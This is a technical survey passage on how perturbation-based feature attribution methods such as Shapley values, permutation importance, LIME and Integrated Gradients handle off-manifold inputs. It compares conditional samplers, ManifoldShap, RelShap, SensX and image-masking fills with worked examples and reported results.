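| Marginal | 1, 0 | 0.057, 0.943 |
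| Conditional | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.575, 0.425 |
| Manifold-restricted | 0.868, 0.132 | 0.868, 0.132 |

Marginal replacement gives the expected answer when δ is 0 and nearly reverses it when δ is 5. The results of the other two methods barely change with δ, but both methods give x₂ some credit even when the model doesn't use it. The restricted method does so because ruling out unlikely values of x₁ raises the average of x₁ once x₂ = 1 is known.

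Taufiq and colleagues computed attributions for 500 points and counted how often x₂ received the larger one. Under marginal replacement, the share rose from 0% at δ = 0 to more than 50% at δ = 5. Under manifold-restricted replacement, it rose from 4% to about 10%. Under conditional replacement, it was already above 30% at δ = 0. If the method used exactly the right region, the restricted attributions would not depend on δ, so the rise under restricted replacement presumably comes from errors in estimating the region.

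### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when an analyst shuffles one column. It has the same weakness, because shuffling is marginal replacement applied to one feature at a time. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

Hooker and Mentch tested it on data for which they knew the right answer:

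y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each of the simulation's 50 runs generated 2,000 observations, with every feature uniform on [0, 1], and fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model. When all the features were independent, the three models ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked those two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear model kept the correct order. With larger samples, the error disappeared at weak correlations and shrank at strong ones.

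A smaller experiment shows why forests go wrong. Hooker and Mentch drew 200 points in which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, and set y equal to x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ is irrelevant. The points lie along the diagonal of a square. A decision tree cuts the square into boxes and predicts the average training output in each box. Suppose shuffling x₂ turns the point (0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9), in an empty corner. Every box must contain training data, so the box covering that corner extends to points that may come from either end of the diagonal. Some trees therefore predict about 0.1 and others about 0.9. If half the trees predict each value, the forest predicts about 0.5 instead of the correct 0.1, and x₂ looks important.

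Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind and found that predictions varied from network to network much more away from the diagonal than near it. How much the shuffled points raise the error therefore depends partly on which network the analyst happened to train.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and only partly reproduced the result. Shuffling again inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ for the forest, but their importance for the neural network stayed close to what it is when the features are independent.

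Borgonovo and colleagues also use a different standard of correctness. They take the true importance of x₁ to be 0.167 when the features are independent but 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, because x₂ then supplies most of what x₁ would add. The linear model gave a value close to 0.167 in both cases, so they count it as wrong when the features are correlated. Yet that model had learned the function almost perfectly, even in the empty corners, so its value was correct as a measure of x₁'s importance to the function and involved no extrapolation error. Part of what researchers in this area call extrapolation error is really the disagreement over marginal and conditional replacement.

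The Boston regression is a clearer case of bad extrapolation. Shuffling the proportion of land zoned for large lots raised the model's mean squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the house values. When Borgonovo and colleagues allowed only replacement values that fitted the other features, the increase fell to 0.72 and the feature no longer ranked first. For a neural network, the importance of highway access was about four times as high without this restriction as with it, though the ranking changed little. A random forest was much less affected, probably because its predictions are averages of training outputs and so can't fall outside their range.

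Hooker and Mentch also compared shuffling with a method that retrains the model on the shuffled data, using models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they only shuffled it but low when they also retrained the model. They warn that an analyst who selected features by shuffling might keep temperature and drop the year, which could harm later predictions. Extrapolation may not fully explain the difference, because the data also include a "feels like" temperature, so a retrained model would lose little accuracy without the actual temperature.

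### Outliers made by the explanation

Frye and colleagues tested local explanations on a task where splicing is especially harmful. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value from the other 15. A standard outlier detector classified every record correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to those first five features.

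Marginal attributions failed this check for a quarter of outliers when the noise was very low and for two thirds when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. Conditional attributions failed far less often. Frye and colleagues could compute them exactly because they had written the distribution themselves, an advantage that analysts of real data don't have.

About half of all records have the opposite hidden value, so filling in missing features from a random record often mixes 0s and 1s. The spliced record then looks like an outlier even if both of its sources were normal. The detector seems to be working correctly, since the spliced records really are unlike the data, although Frye and colleagues describe this as uncontrolled model behaviour. The explanation is misleading because it compares a real outlier with artificial ones.

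Frye and colleagues found another sign of this problem in data on abalone, a kind of shellfish. A neural network classified the animals as young or old from eight physical characteristics, most of them closely related weights and lengths. The researchers defined global attributions as shares of the model's accuracy. Marginal replacement gave one feature a large negative share, as if the network would be more accurate without it, while conditional replacement gave every feature a positive share.

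Someone can also build a model to behave differently on off-manifold inputs, so that its explanation looks harmless while its predictions on the data barely change. In the census experiment by Frye and colleagues, two networks both had 85% accuracy and agreed on 98.5% of the data, but the second had a marginal attribution of zero for sex.

### Thinly populated regions

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs, but it can still depend on very rare ones. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, give a formal test. Let p(x) be the density of the data at input x, and take any two models that satisfy this condition at every input:

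|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × p(x) ≤ ε

The models must be close where data are plentiful but may differ a lot where data are scarce. For instance, at a density of 0.01, an ε of 0.01 lets them differ by up to 1. A value function is *robust* if there is a fixed number T such that, for any feature set S, v(S) never differs by more than T × ε between two such models.

Yeh and colleagues prove that fixed-baseline and conditional value functions both fail. For conditional replacement, suppose a rare condition affects one patient in 10,000, and two models differ by 1 for those patients and agree on everyone else. With probabilities in place of densities, ε is at most 0.0001. To explain a prediction for a patient with the condition, conditional replacement fills in the other features from patients who also have it. The models differ by 1 for all of those patients, so the values of v also differ by 1, which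 is at least 10,000 × ε. A rarer condition would make the multiple larger, so no fixed T is enough.

This is compatible with the bound from Lin and colleagues, because they count the rare patients as part of the real data, and the two models disagree on those patients.

The test is very demanding. When every feature is known, v normally equals the model's prediction, and the two models give the rare patient different predictions. So a value function that returns the prediction must fail unless the method excludes people from thinly populated regions. Taufiq and colleagues' method passes with a restriction of this kind, and Yeh and colleagues' method passes by multiplying the model's output by the data density. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against conditional replacement than it may sound.

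Yeh and colleagues also used census data to compare a model with a known bias by sex with a second that made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases. In the second model, the marginal and fixed-baseline attributions for sex became negative. The conditional attributions, which they estimated in two ways, fell by more than half. In their own comparison, Frye and colleagues had found that conditional attributions hardly changed.

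Estimation may account for some of this difference. One of the two estimates relied on a classifier that separates real inputs from artificial ones, and Yeh and colleagues limited its output to between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability. Even an impossible input would then keep a little weight. Reported conditional attributions are always estimates, so off-manifold inputs may still have some influence on them.

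### When off-manifold inputs are the right probe

Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour on inputs unlike the data as "extrapolation, not interpretation". That description suits someone who wants to know why a real applicant was rejected. But the model accepts any input in the right format, and its responses to these inputs are also part of how it behaves.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes breaking the dependence between features as a way to uncover how a model would behave if its inputs changed, which is what an auditor needs to know to establish that the model never uses a certain entry. If the output never changes when the auditor varies that entry across all combinations of the other entries, the model doesn't depend on it, which conditional replacement can't establish.

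Mase and colleagues want to keep impossible inputs out of explanations, but they accept permutation importance as a "one way diagnostic". If shuffling a feature hardly affects accuracy, the model probably makes little use of it. If accuracy falls sharply, the feature may be important, or the model may extrapolate badly.

Off-manifold inputs also matter if the population later changes. Suppose the model with δ = 5 goes into use and the correlation between its two features then falls from 0.85 to 0. About 16% of real inputs would lie outside the original region, and the prediction for each would be wrong by 5x₂. Marginal attributions computed before the change would have shown that the model depends on x₂, while conditional and manifold-restricted attributions would not have shown it. The change in Greenland's climate that made the latent heat flux important is a physical example of the same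 risk.

Databases can contain combinations of values that are impossible in reality. No patient has a systolic pressure below the diastolic one, but a nurse can enter the two numbers in the wrong order. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which uses only observed records, relies on data cleaning to remove impossible combinations. A hospital that wants to know how its model handles a typing error has to run the model on records with that error. Averaging over random splices is a poor substitute because it weights each combination by how often splicing creates it, which has little to do with how often nurses make that mistake.

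Rare but possible combinations are harder to deal with. A drug-dosing model trained on data that include no children with a particular kidney disease might make serious errors for them, but a method that keeps to regions with plenty of data will never run the model on such a child. Mase and colleagues agree that possible but unobserved combinations could be useful, but they consider it exceedingly difficult to separate possible inputs from impossible ones using a sample alone. Someone who knows the subject can often tell them apart. A doctor, for example, knows that the child could exist and that the pregnant man in a records system is probably an error.

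### Two tests

Whether off-manifold inputs belong in an explanation usually depends on whether the changed input could occur in use, and whether the conclusion is about the function itself or its behaviour on real cases.

If a conclusion is about the function a model computes, the inputs used to test it don't have to be possible. The claim that a hiring model ignores sex is about the function, so a good lifter who is not male is a fair test, even if no such applicant could occur. But whether the model treats men and women alike depends on real cases, so testing that requires realistic inputs.

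If the conclusion concerns real cases, the perturbation distribution should weight inputs that could occur, including drifted data and typing errors, by roughly how often the analyst expects to see them. It should exclude inputs that could not occur. The artificial outliers do not meet this standard, because the detector's users want to know how a flagged record differs from normal ones.

When the answer to the first test is unclear, an analyst can still check the model's predictions on the changed inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues plot predictions on shuffled data next to those on the original data. If the two sets cover a similar range, the model may still be extrapolating badly, as the forest did when it predicted 0.5 instead of 0.1. If they differ as much as they did for the Boston regression, even an analyst who knows nothing about housing can see that a prediction of minus a million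 dollars should not be used to explain a valuation of $6,000.

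## Methods that keep perturbed inputs close to the data

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs by definition, but the true conditional distributions are unknown. The analyst has to estimate them from the data, with a separate distribution for each subset of known features. With 14 features, there are 16,382 subsets, excluding the empty and full sets. Some methods estimate these distributions, while others try to avoid having to.

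### Estimating the missing values

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared the main samplers. The simplest assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, so it needs only their means, variances and correlations. Suppose heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10, weights average 70 kg with a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation is 0.6. For a person who is 195 cm tall, the sampler draws weights with:

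- mean = 70 + 0.6 × 15 × (195 − 170)/10 = 92.5 kg
- standard deviation = 15 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 12 kg

A weight below 45 kg comes up in about 5% of marginal draws but only about 0.004% of these.

Real weights are not normally distributed, and a *Gaussian copula* can allow for that. It converts each value to its rank, and each rank to the matching value of a standard normal variable. It then draws the missing features on that scale and converts them back. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) points out that this method is flexible about each feature's own distribution but restrictive about how features depend on each other. For example, if x₁ is symmetric around 0 and x₂ = x₁², then x₁ determines x₂ completely, but their correlation is zero. A Gaussian copula would treat them as independent and draw values as marginal replacement does.

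Other samplers assume no particular shape for the distribution. The *empirical* method gives each training record a weight that decreases as its distance from the known values grows, then averages over the records with the largest weights. It works badly when many features are known, because few records are close on all of them. Widening the search brings in less similar records, and if every record counts as similar, the method becomes marginal replacement.

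A *conditional inference tree* splits the training records into groups according to the known features and draws the missing ones from the person's group. It handles categorical features such as occupation, but each subset of features needs its own tree. A *variational autoencoder*, a neural network trained to reconstruct hidden values, covers every subset with one model. Yeh and colleagues object that an earlier autoencoder of this kind could return samples that changed the known values. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) uses another tree-based sampler, with a setting that adjusts the result between conditional and marginal importance.

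Olsen and colleagues found that samplers that assume a distribution were the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. Analysts can rarely count on that. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* repeated one of the simulations and found the same advantage on normally distributed data, but these samplers were notably less accurate when the data followed a different distribution.

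### Learning the value function directly

An analyst can also estimate the conditional value function v(S) by regression, without sampling. This function is the average of the model's output f(x) given the features in S, and that average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. A regression that predicts f(x) from those features by minimizing squared error therefore estimates v(S). It needs only real records and the model's predictions for them, so the model never has to run on an artificial input.

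Analysts can fit a separate regression for each subset of features, or train a single regression for all subsets on copies of each record with every possible set of features hidden. The number of copies grows quickly with the number of features. In an example from Olsen and colleagues, 1,000 records become 254,000 rows with 8 features and more than 65 million with 16.

Yeh and colleagues point out that if no two records share a value for any feature, a sufficiently flexible regression can reproduce each training record's prediction from any one of its features. Every feature of that record then gets the same attribution, as it would with exact matching. Penalties that stop the regression from memorising the training records reduce this problem, but the attributions then depend partly on the penalty.

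The 2026 study used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It makes predictions on a new table without further training, which avoids most of the computation needed to fit thousands of regressions. The scores below are the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated v(S), so lower is better. Even a perfect estimate would score above zero, because a few known features rarely determine the prediction completely.

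| Dataset | Marginal | Autoencoder | Best earlier separate regression | TabPFN, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 features | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.185 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income, 14 features | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

On the abalone data, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the autoencoder nearly 12 hours, but only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor. On the census data, explaining predictions for 162 people took three days with TabPFN and 35 days with tree-based regression. On the diabetes data, where the model being explained was linear, plain linear regression came within 0.001 of TabPFN's score in under two seconds.

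The paper describes TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regression on the last two datasets. That is fair for census income but understates the gap for wine, where some versions of TabPFN scored no better than marginal replacement. The wine model was a random forest, whose predictions change in jumps, and a regression suited to smooth changes fits them poorly. Olsen and colleagues had already recommended using a regression similar in form to the model being explained.

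TabPFN also did badly when a single fit covered all subsets and treated the unknown features as missing. On a seven-feature version of the abalone data, its newer versions scored between 5.1 and 6.5 this way, compared with about 1.14 with separate fits. It probably did badly because its training tables seldom had whole columns missing.

### Thresholds and weights

Taufiq and colleagues' manifold-restricted method, ManifoldShap, needs less than a full set of conditional distributions. It only has to judge whether an input is realistic:

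1. Choose a region that holds most of the data.
2. Train a classifier, g, that returns 1 for inputs inside the region and 0 for those outside.
3. Draw the missing features as in marginal replacement.
4. Average the model's output over the draws that fall inside:

v(S) = E[f × g] / E[g]

The draws take no more computation than ordinary marginal replacement. But if only 1% of them fall inside the region, 1,000 draws leave just 10 to average, so the estimate will be noisy.

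The analyst has to set the edge of the region, either as a minimum density or as a share of the data to include. Taufiq and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, since a larger region brings back more of the model's behaviour far from the data and a smaller one moves the result further from marginal replacement. Their normal example with a correlation of 0.85 shows how much this can matter. For f = x₁ at the point (1, 1), the attributions are:

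| Share of data in the region | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Marginal replacement gives 1 and 0, and conditional replacement gives 0.575 and 0.425. Changing the threshold therefore moves the answer most of the way from one result to the other, and the model does not determine which threshold to use.

Taufiq and colleagues also tested ManifoldShap against deliberate tampering. They built classifiers that used only race on realistic inputs and only two made-up columns elsewhere. They used two datasets, one on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and the other on crime in American communities. Marginal and conditional replacement both ranked a made-up column first more often than race. For conditional replacement, this happened because the made-up columns were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and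 never ranked a made-up column first. However, the test favoured ManifoldShap because the tampering began at the edge of the same region that the researchers had estimated for the experiment, whereas an auditor would not know where a company's tampering began.

Yeh and colleagues use the density as a weight instead of a cut-off. They fill in the missing features from a baseline b, run the model once, and multiply the output by the estimated density of the combined input:

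v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) × p(x_S, b_R)

With this value function, an unlikely combination of feature values has little effect, whatever the model returns for it. The paper proves that it is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms requiring faithfulness to both the model and the data. It also takes little computation, whereas sampling from a conditional distribution may take 10 to 100 model runs for each subset.

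The drawback is that the attributions explain f × p instead of f. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2), so f × p is proportional to exp(−x₂²/2). In the version that averages over many baselines, x₁ therefore gets an attribution of zero everywhere, although it is the only feature the model uses. Even if a model returned 1 for everyone, its features would still get attributions, which would describe how common the person's values are. That seems to me a lot to give up for robustness, at least for someone who wants to explain a prediction.

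### Moving at right angles to the data

Data with many features often lie near a surface of much lower dimension. *EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) learns a map from the records to that surface, fits a flat approximation to the surface around the input and several other records, and adds noise at right angles to that approximation. An existing method such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near one input, then uses the resulting points.

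The argument for perturbing records at right angles to the data surface is that it better preserves the distances between them. Suppose two records are 10 units apart and each moves by 1 unit. If they move along the line that joins them, the distance can grow to 12 or shrink to 8. If they move at right angles to that line, the distance grows to at most √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2. Vu and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this for small movements, assuming that the data lie in a flat subspace. Preserving distances matters if, for example, the records form a letter C and the model's output rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Noise along the surface can then move an input across the gap between the ends, where the output jumps.

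The EMaP paper tests the method on four text, two tabular and two image datasets, and reports that it can improve explanations and protect them from models that detect artificial inputs. But EMaP moves inputs at right angles to the data, and the data contain no information in that direction. In the earlier example of one height recorded in two units, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model is x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂). Moving at right angles raises x₁ by t and lowers x₂ by t, which changes the output by t(1 + 2c). The change is t if c = 0 and 21t if c = 10, although both models make the same prediction for every real person.

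Vu and colleagues want the information that points off the data provide. They show that points on either side of a line of data can reveal the angle at which a classifier's boundary crosses it, which points along the line can't. This helps someone who wants to understand the function but may mislead someone interested in real cases. EMaP therefore places its inputs a short distance off the data, and the analyst has to choose that distance.

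### Real records and database rules

The strictest repair runs the model on no changed inputs at all. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting propose DFAX, which compares the records that the model puts in the person's predicted class with all the others. The score of a feature is:

density of the person's value in the predicted class − density of that value in the other classes

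DFAX estimates each density by fitting a smooth curve to the records. It doesn't need the model once the predictions have been recorded, so an auditor who has a company's decisions can use it without access to the company's software. Li and Ting report that it was more effective and faster than rival methods on ten datasets with 7 to 784 features.

DFAX scores describe which feature values go with which predictions, and that can differ from what the model uses. For example, the model that recommends movers only if they are male ignores lifting ability. If every good lifter is male and 30% of men lift well, then, using shares instead of densities, being male scores 1 − 0 = 1, but lifting well also scores 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. DFAX can also miss features that the model does use, because it looks at one feature at a time. If a model approves people whenever two independent standard normal features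 have the same sign, each feature has the same distribution among approved and rejected people, so both scores are zero for everyone.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, keep artificial inputs but forbid those that break a known rule. Many tables used for training come from databases in which one column determines another. An applicant's age might determine a life stage of young, middle or older, for example. RelShap works in five steps:

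1. Collect such rules from the database's design, the query that produced the table, and the table itself.
2. Pick a subset of features to treat as known.
3. Add every feature whose value the rules then determine.
4. Fill in the rest from a background record, subject to the remaining rules.
5. Reuse the stored result if the same extended subset comes up again.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a lender rejects a 35-year-old. KernelSHAP combines that age with the life stage "older" from another applicant and ranks life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. RelShap gives life stage an attribution of 0 and ranks age first. They note that this zero is not guaranteed. Knowing only the life stage limits the possible ages, so life stage can receive a nonzero attribution even if the model ignores it.

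They also built a predictor that used only age on possible records, with an extra term for life stage on impossible ones, much like the δ model of Taufiq and colleagues. They counted how many feature subsets led to a broken rule:

| Method | Subsets that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| Conditional replacement, estimated | 4.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap always ranked age first, and the other methods sometimes did not. The comparison somewhat favors RelShap, which had the exact rule while its two closest competitors had to estimate it. Still, it confirms that estimated distributions produce some inputs describing people who could not exist. The problem was far more common on real data, where an average of 64% to 74% of subsets, depending on which standard sampling method was used, broke at least one rule of the simplest kind.

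Finding the rules took under 12 seconds for seven of the nine datasets and about eight minutes for the slowest. But the rules can be wrong. If every applicant in a small table has a different income, for example, income appears to determine every other column. Lee and colleagues therefore ask users to inspect the rules, and acknowledge that a false rule would carry over into the explanations. An optional mode that traces values back to the original database has a similar weakness. In the example, only one applicant is 35, so the mode fills in that applicant's job status and spending from age alone. Database rules also don't exclude combinations that are merely unlikely, such as a person who is 195 cm tall and weighs 45 kg.

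### Calibrated ranges instead of background data

Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026), in *SensX*, do without background data and make no attempt to imitate real records. They adapt the Morris method of elementary effects to a single prediction. An earlier version, *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning* (2025), sets out the procedure:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for every feature, which together form a box.
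2. For a factor δ between 0 and 1, let each feature move up or down by δ times its full range, without leaving the box.
3. Draw 1,000 uniform inputs at each of 50 values of δ, and find the point beyond which the median output stops changing much.
4. Draw random endpoints within that distance. Walk from the original input to each endpoint, changing one feature at a time in random order.
5. Divide each absolute change in output by the size of the step, and average over the walks.

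On a synthetic benchmark where the relevant features vary by input, SensX reached 95% top-2 accuracy, while the best version of KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients reached 58%. Top-2 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the two highest-ranked features are both relevant. The earlier version of the paper describes such a benchmark with ten features, where the tenth determines whether features 1 to 4 or 5 to 8 set the label. Five features are relevant to each input (the tenth and the four in the selected group), so random guessing would score 22%.

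The benchmark suits SensX because its features are independent, so changing them independently does little harm. It also scores methods on whether they find every feature the function uses at the input being explained, but a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero if its effect there matches its average effect.

SensX also runs on models that are too large for KernelSHAP. For an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, SensX needed up to 7 minutes per walk and 10 GB of memory. KernelSHAP would have needed at least 33 TB.

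Aggarwal and colleagues say that the method needs no training data or arbitrary reference inputs. But it does need limits for the box, and every application in the earlier version used the smallest box that contained the training set. A single mistyped value in that set could widen the box. Perturbations within the box are uniform and independent, so when features are correlated, many of the perturbed inputs are off-manifold.

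SensX is close to a Shapley method with a uniform perturbation distribution. If it averaged the signed changes over the walks without dividing by the step, it would give exactly those Shapley values with the sign reversed. Its scores therefore still depend on the range of the perturbations. In the first example of this report, f = x₁ − x₂² at x₂ = 4, the score of x₂ is the average of z + 4 over the range, where z is the perturbed value of x₂. This average is 7.5 on [2, 5] and 9 on [2, 8]. SensX doesn't report a sign, so its score can't change sign as the Shapley value did.

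Dividing by the step also makes the scores depend on units, as with elementary effects that are not rescaled. Recording a feature in centimetres instead of metres would divide its score by 100. This matters less for images, whose pixels share a scale, than for data such as loan applications, whose columns have different scales.

The calibration also relies on random changes moving the median output. For example, for f = x₁x₂ at the point (0, 0), in a box centred there, the output is positive as often as negative at every δ. The median therefore stays at 0 and the calibration finds no range, even though both features affect the output. Aggarwal and colleagues treat this result as a sign that the method is not valid for the chosen output, so the user at least gets a warning.

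Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct the model's confidence on perturbed inputs instead of changing the perturbations.

### The choice that remains

Each repair removes one choice of distribution and asks for another, shown in the last column.

| Method | Data needed | Model runs | Credit for unused features | Density estimate | Remaining choice |
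|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional sampler | Records | Many per subset | Yes | Yes, for every subset | Sampler |
| Direct regression | Records and predictions | One per record | Yes | No | Type of regression |
| ManifoldShap | Records | Same as marginal | Yes | Only to mark the region | Threshold |
| Yeh and colleagues | Records and a baseline | One per subset | Yes | Yes, as a weight | Baseline and density model |
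| EMaP | Records | One per changed input | Possible | No, but a fitted surface | Size of the noise |
| DFAX | Records and predictions | None beyond the predictions | Yes | Yes, for each feature | Smoothness of the curves |
| RelShap | Records and rules | Same as its base method, or fewer | Possible | No | Rules and background data |
| SensX | Limits for each feature | One per feature per walk, plus calibration | No | No | Box |

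Accuracy scores can help an analyst choose how to estimate conditional replacement, but not whether to use it. The squared gap in the TabPFN comparison is smallest for the exact conditional value function, so it can show which sampler or regression comes closest to that target. Marginal replacement would score poorly even if an auditor wanted to know whether the model uses a certain column. For ManifoldShap, the best-scoring threshold would be the one that most closely imitated conditional replacement, although Taufiq and colleagues designed the method to avoid some of conditional replacement's results. An analyst can still recompute the attributions at several thresholds. If x₂ gets 0.13 at one reasonable setting and 0.35 at another, reporting either number alone would hide most of the uncertainty.

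## Masking images and text, and replacing internal activations

An explanation method can replace a missing income with another applicant's income, but it has no such obvious substitute for a missing image region. Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so the method must still fill the region with something. The resulting explanation depends on what the method fills in and which regions it removes together.

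### LIME's masks and weights

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default recipe of LIME, one of the most popular methods:

1. Split the image into *superpixels*, small patches of similar colour.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, keep every superpixel with probability ½ and fill the others with their own average colour, or with one fixed colour.
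3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls as more superpixels go missing.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the superpixels present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

If a share t of the superpixels is missing, the weight is:

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

The *width* ν, 0.25 by default, sets how quickly the weight falls. At this setting, a copy missing 10% of its superpixels gets a weight of 0.98, and a copy missing half gets 0.50. In an image with 72 superpixels, nearly all copies lose between 38% and 62% of them, and their weights range from about 0.7 to 0.3. LIME therefore mostly describes how the model responds to images missing about half their superpixels, even though the "L" in its name stands for "local".

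The distribution of masks can change an attribution even when the fill stays the same. Suppose a model outputs 1 if four particular regions are all visible and 0 otherwise. Occlusion, which hides one region at a time, gives each of the four an attribution of 1. Shapley values give each ¼. LIME with a very large kernel width gives each ⅛. Its score is the average output when the region is visible minus the average when it is hidden, and the other three regions are all visible in one eighth of the masks. Garreau and Mardaoui found the same pattern when they ran LIME on a simple shape detector for handwritten digits.

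The effect of a kernel width depends on the distance formula used with it. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, also use 0.25, but their weight is exp(−k/0.25²), where k is the number of missing superpixels. With 20 superpixels, a copy with half missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one copy in 50,000 has at most one superpixel missing, so very few copies affect the regression, and the penalty that keeps its coefficients small dominates the fit. They attribute LIME's instability to this. In one example with 16,384 copies, the explanations from two random seeds had an overlap score below 0.4, where 1 means identical. With the cosine-based weights in the default recipe, half-masked copies still affect the fit, so any instability there needs another explanation.

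Tan and colleagues propose drawing masks in proportion to their weights, which targets the same explanation with far fewer samples. The width still matters, because at 0.25 their sampler would keep each superpixel with probability 0.9999999 and hardly ever mask anything.

Width can also change an attribution's sign. A straight line fitted to f(x) = x³ − x around x = 0, using inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, has slope 3s² − 1, which is −0.25 for s = 0.5 and +2 for s = 1. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that a slight change of width flipped the sign of 20% of LIME's coefficients for a random forest trained on German credit data. *Green LIME* (2025) suggests a small width for highly nonlinear models but notes that researchers have no agreed way to set it.

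### Grey, blurred and inpainted regions

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested how well different fills remove an object. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and checked whether a classifier still predicted the correct species.

| Fill | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
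| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring part of an image leaves some of the evidence visible, and a grey patch in the shape of a bird still shows the bird's outline. An *inpainter*, a neural network that fills holes with plausible content, removes both the evidence and the outline. Filling with noise gives the lowest score, but that doesn't make it the best fill, because a classifier can also fail when the image is unusual.

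A photograph of a freight car shows how an unusual-looking input can distort an explanation. The classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832 for the original image. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391. Greying out much of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. A method that measured importance by these drops would rank the background above the car.

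Inpainting is a form of conditional replacement, and it has the same side effect as in tables. A region that the rest of the image makes predictable receives little attribution, even if the classifier relies on it. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of a freight car, the inpainter completed the car, so the probability fell less. Inpainters also fail outside the task they were trained for. When Agarwal and Nguyen used theirs to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks.

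LIME's default fill, the superpixel's average colour, has a related weakness. If a superpixel is already nearly uniform in colour, replacing it with its average barely changes the image. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the superpixel's coefficient can then be near zero even if the region is important.

The fill also affects claims about which pixels are enough for a model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a network's internal summary of an image, with a blurred copy of the image behind them. Over 10 images, the similarity to the original summary averaged 0.918 with blurred surroundings but 0.740 with grey ones, so the selected pixels were enough only when combined with the blur.

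*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to repaint the most important patches to look like the classifier's second-choice class. Unlike replacing the patches with grey, this can test why the classifier chose one class over a particular alternative.

### Why black pixels get no credit

Integrated Gradients doesn't cut holes in the image. It starts from a baseline image, usually all black, and moves in a straight line to the real one. The attribution of pixel i is:

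(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of f with respect to pixel i along the line

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value and bᵢ is its baseline value. If both are black, the first factor is zero, so the attribution is zero however the model uses that pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts receive no attribution. The article also describes a patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal but is given no importance when the baseline is 0.

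A two-pixel model makes the effect easy to calculate. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, and let f = (1 − x₁)x₂, which is highest when the first pixel is black and the second is white. The image is (0, 1), so the output is 1.

| Baseline | Credit for the black pixel | Credit for the white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (½, ½) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Opposite (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
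| Average over uniform noise | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The "opposite" baseline changes every pixel as much as possible. This avoids the blind spot, but according to the article, the baseline doesn't represent missing information because it contains a lot of information about the original image. A blurred baseline favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. A single random baseline can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines corrects this, but the analyst then has to choose the distribution to draw them from.

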